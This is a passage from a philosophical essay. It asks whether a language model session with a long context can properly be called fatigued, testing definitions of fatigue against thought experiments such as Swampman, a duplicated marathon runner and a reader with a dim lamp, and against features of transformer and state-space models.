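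Davidson also imagined a suitable duplicate. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and moves into his house, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson argued that Swampman does not recognise the friends, since he has never met them, and that his words and thoughts have no meaning until he has a past of his own.

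Now suppose the lightning strikes a runner at the end of a marathon. The duplicate's muscles are as exhausted as the runner's, but he has never taken a step. He wants to sit down, could not run a mile, and will feel much better after a night's sleep.

He does not have muscle fatigue by the 2001 review's definition, because no exercise has reduced his strength. The 1990 definition does not mention exercise, but it requires a loss of capacity, and he has never been stronger than he is now. Rudroff and colleagues' definition also excludes him, because it requires a decrease. But he would count as fatigued by the criteria for side effects, which consider only his present condition.

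The duplicate would also have state fatigue in Skau and colleagues' sense, because he feels that he needs rest. They reject an older definition that refers to the "awareness" of a decreased capacity, partly because people can be aware only of what is true. The duplicate may feel that his strength has dropped, but it has not, so he can't be aware of a drop.

The cancer definition gives a mixed result. If a tumour is making a patient tired, a duplicate of the patient has the same tumour and is tired because of it. But if the tiredness is left over from chemotherapy that ended a year ago, a strict reader of the definition would exclude the duplicate, because he has never had chemotherapy.

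Ordinary usage seems to support calling the marathon duplicate tired. People say they woke up tired, or that a fever has made them tired, when they have done nothing strenuous. The duplicate also needs exactly what a tired runner needs. But he can't be tired *from the marathon*, and this longer phrase works like "sunburned". Physiologists probably include exercise in their definition because they want to study its effects, and a low force reading could also come from illness, injury or lack of effort. Engineers could make the same distinction about a duplicate of a cracked drill pipe. The duplicate pipe has never borne a load, so its cracks are not fatigue cracks, but it would be as dangerous to use as the original.

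Some philosophers object to the thought experiment. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking* argues that it fails because its own conditions are not taken seriously, especially that Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. This may affect whether Swampman can think about Davidson's house, but it has less to do with whether he is physically able to walk there.

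A more serious objection is that the feeling of tiredness may be *about* something, such as the body's need for rest, much as thirst is about the need for water. If a state can be about something only because of its past, as Davidson held for beliefs, then the duplicate's heavy feeling is not yet a feeling of needing rest. He is too weak to run either way, so this objection affects how we describe his feelings more than what he can do.

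An engineer can duplicate a language model session by copying its cache to another machine. If an exact duplicate of a tired marathon runner would also be tired, then the copied session's lack of past work does not show that it isn't fatigued. The same goes for a freshly started replay of the session. Someone who thinks that fatigue requires a history can reply that the original session is fatigued and the copy is not, just as two people can have identical skin but only the one burned by the sun is sunburned.

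But even this reply holds only if the original session's work caused the decline, and there is reason to doubt that. More exercise generally makes muscles more fatigued. A transformer running without a cache does far more work on the same text than one running with a cache, yet its accuracy should fall by the same amount. The work affects accuracy only through the text it adds to the context.

### A tired reader and a dim lamp

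If fatigue is a present condition, it seems reasonable to require that it belong to the subject doing the task and that it outlast its cause.

Imagine two people who read the same page aloud and make the same number of mistakes. One has been up all night but has a good lamp, and the other has slept well but has a lamp so dim that the letters blur. We can't tell which is which by counting mistakes, but a better lamp would stop the rested reader's mistakes at once and do little for the tired reader.

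Changing the page is slightly more complicated, because large print will help the reader in dim light but may also help the tired reader. Tired people do better on easier tasks too. The fair comparison is with a rested person reading the same large print in the same light. The reader in dim light should do as well as that person, but the tired reader will probably still make more mistakes.

This comparison exposes a gap in some of the definitions. Suppose the battery in the rested reader's lamp slowly runs down during the evening. Performance falls with time on the task, so this reader shows fatigability as Skau and colleagues define it, although a new battery would solve the problem. Rudroff and colleagues' definition handles this case better because it requires the decline to result from changes in the person, though they say the environment can matter.

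Some kinds of muscle fatigue disappear very quickly when hard work stops, while others last for hours. But even in the quickest cases, the muscle needs some time to regain its strength after the weight comes off.

Fatigue may have to be a condition of the subject that outlasts its stimulus, but not every such condition is fatigue. Someone who comes indoors from bright snow may read badly for several minutes, even under a good lamp, while their eyes adjust. A drunk person also reads badly under any lamp, long after the last drink.

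### Which part of a language model could be tired

To apply the comparison to a language model, we have to decide what corresponds to the reader. If the weights do, then the long text corresponds to the page, and accuracy returns as soon as the model is given a short text. The same weights can answer one user's short question correctly while failing on another user's long history, whereas tiredness in the weights would affect both users.

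Weights can also be in poor condition for reasons other than use. Marwah and colleagues compared models running at 16-bit precision with versions compressed to 4 bits, using the same prompts and random seeds. Drift and attention to the prompt were similar, but the compressed versions' entropy collapsed further and less predictably. Such a change is in the model itself and affects every text it processes. But it comes from compression rather than use, and rest would not undo it, so it is closer to what Roussos calls weakness. Models such as TTT-E2E may be an exception, because they change some of their own weights as they read, and an old text could therefore have a lasting effect on how they do a new task.

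The session is a better candidate for fatigue because it includes the cache, which differs between long and short texts. But if the software deletes the irrelevant text and rebuilds the cache, the session should perform as well as one that never processed that text, much like the reader who gets a better lamp.

Deleting text from the context has a different effect from sleep, although one could call it the session's form of sleep. After a night's sleep, a tired reader can return to the same page and read it well, whereas the model fails again as soon as the deleted text is put back. If the entire context is deleted, it is also unclear whether the same session still exists to recover.

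Mamba-2 comes closer to meeting the condition. After reading a text, it keeps only a fixed-size state, in which the stored items may interfere with each other. Removing the text at that point would not help, because the model no longer has access to it. Any resulting degradation is a property of the session and outlasts the input, although it would not go away during a pause.

The whole process includes an agent's files and whatever it has changed in the outside world. A misleading note that an agent saves on Monday can spoil its work on Tuesday, in a new session with a short context. Even if we count the notes as part of the agent, so that the problem belongs to the agent and outlasts Monday's context, it need not be fatigue. Correcting one line in the file would fix it, and another model that read the same note could make the same mistake.

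### The same message after a different history

The best case for session-level fatigue compares two conversations with the same model, one new and one with a long history. Someone sends the same message in each, and the message contains everything needed for a correct answer. The model does worse in the long conversation. If the message is the input, the difference must lie in the state of the session when the message arrives. Psychologists could use a similar comparison to show that a person is tired, by giving them the same test in the morning and the evening.

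In Laban and Hayashi's experiments, GPT-4o did worse on a complete set of instructions when the set came at the end of a conversation than when it came in a single message. Marwah and colleagues also kept the question and evidence the same in their filler test, and drift and entropy became more variable as the filler grew. But they measured internal signals instead of correct answers, so their test is weaker evidence of worse performance.

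The earlier text is still part of the input when the model processes a new message, and the model draws directly on the keys and values of the old messages. Comparing its performance with and without that text is like comparing one person tested at a desk covered with the day's papers to another tested at an empty desk. A tired person does worse even after the papers are put away.

A defender of session fatigue can reasonably reply that a person's memory is also a record of past input. A newspaper read in the morning can affect someone in the evening only because it changed their brain, and we wouldn't say it is still part of the evening's input. Likewise, the keys and values are already inside the session when a new message arrives. The earlier text counts as input only if we draw the boundary around the whole context rather than around each new message.

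This answer rebuts the claim that the session has no internal state. It doesn't establish fatigue, because memory can make people perform worse without making them tired. A juror who has heard false testimony may reach the wrong verdict, and sleep won't correct it. Someone trying to remember a long shopping list may make mistakes in simple sums until they write the list down.

Fatigue can also persist without any memory of the exertion that caused it, as it would in someone with severe amnesia who spent the day moving furniture. In an ordinary transformer session, no effect of the old messages remains once the software has removed them and rebuilt the cache. For the same reason, a session can't be tired without a record of some earlier text, whereas people can be tired after hours of watching an empty radar screen.

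The defender could still say that a transformer has only one store, and that being fatigued in such a system means having too much in it. That usage is coherent, but Chroma's experiments suggest it would not be very informative. Models did better when the same amount of text was in random order, so the amount in the store does not alone determine how much performance declines. "Overloaded" or "distracted" would probably be more accurate terms.

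Calling the problem "fatigue" also affects which remedies people try. In *Chatsparent*, Marwah and colleagues call their one-line focus check PAUSE, but it gives the model no rest, so any benefit would have to come from the words it adds.

### What each definition implies

The table applies the definitions to the marathon runner's duplicate and to an ordinary long-context transformer session. For the session, "exercise" and "load" mean processing tokens, and "force" means accuracy.

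| What fatigue requires | Runner's duplicate | Transformer session |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise has reduced maximal force | No | No, because extra work on the same text makes no difference |
| Capacity has fallen under a load, and rest can restore it | No, because it has never fallen | No, because a pause changes nothing |
| Repeated loading has degraded the material | No | No, because old cache entries stay intact |
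| Tiredness related to cancer or its treatment | No, if the runner was healthy | Does not apply |
| A general state of weakness and low energy | Yes | Doubtful, because some abilities can remain perfect |
| Performance falls over time on a task | Not until he starts a task | Yes, if accuracy falls as the session goes on |
| Performance falls because of changes in the subject | No, because it has not fallen | Yes, if the cache counts as part of the subject |
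| A present condition of the subject that outlasts the stimulus | Yes | No, because it ends when the text is gone |

The definition based on performance over time gives the strongest support for attributing fatigue to the session, and it would also apply to the rested reader whose lamp is running down. It fits the running-sum experiments, in which models became less accurate from one turn to the next. It fits Chroma's needle tests less well. In those tests, the model gives one short answer after one long text and the researchers compare separate sessions, so no session has an earlier score to decline from.

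The other "yes" depends on counting the cache as part of the subject. Someone who counts it can say that the session changed and that the change made its answers worse. They would have to say the same of a session that loaded its cache a second ago, unless they require the subject to have scored better before.
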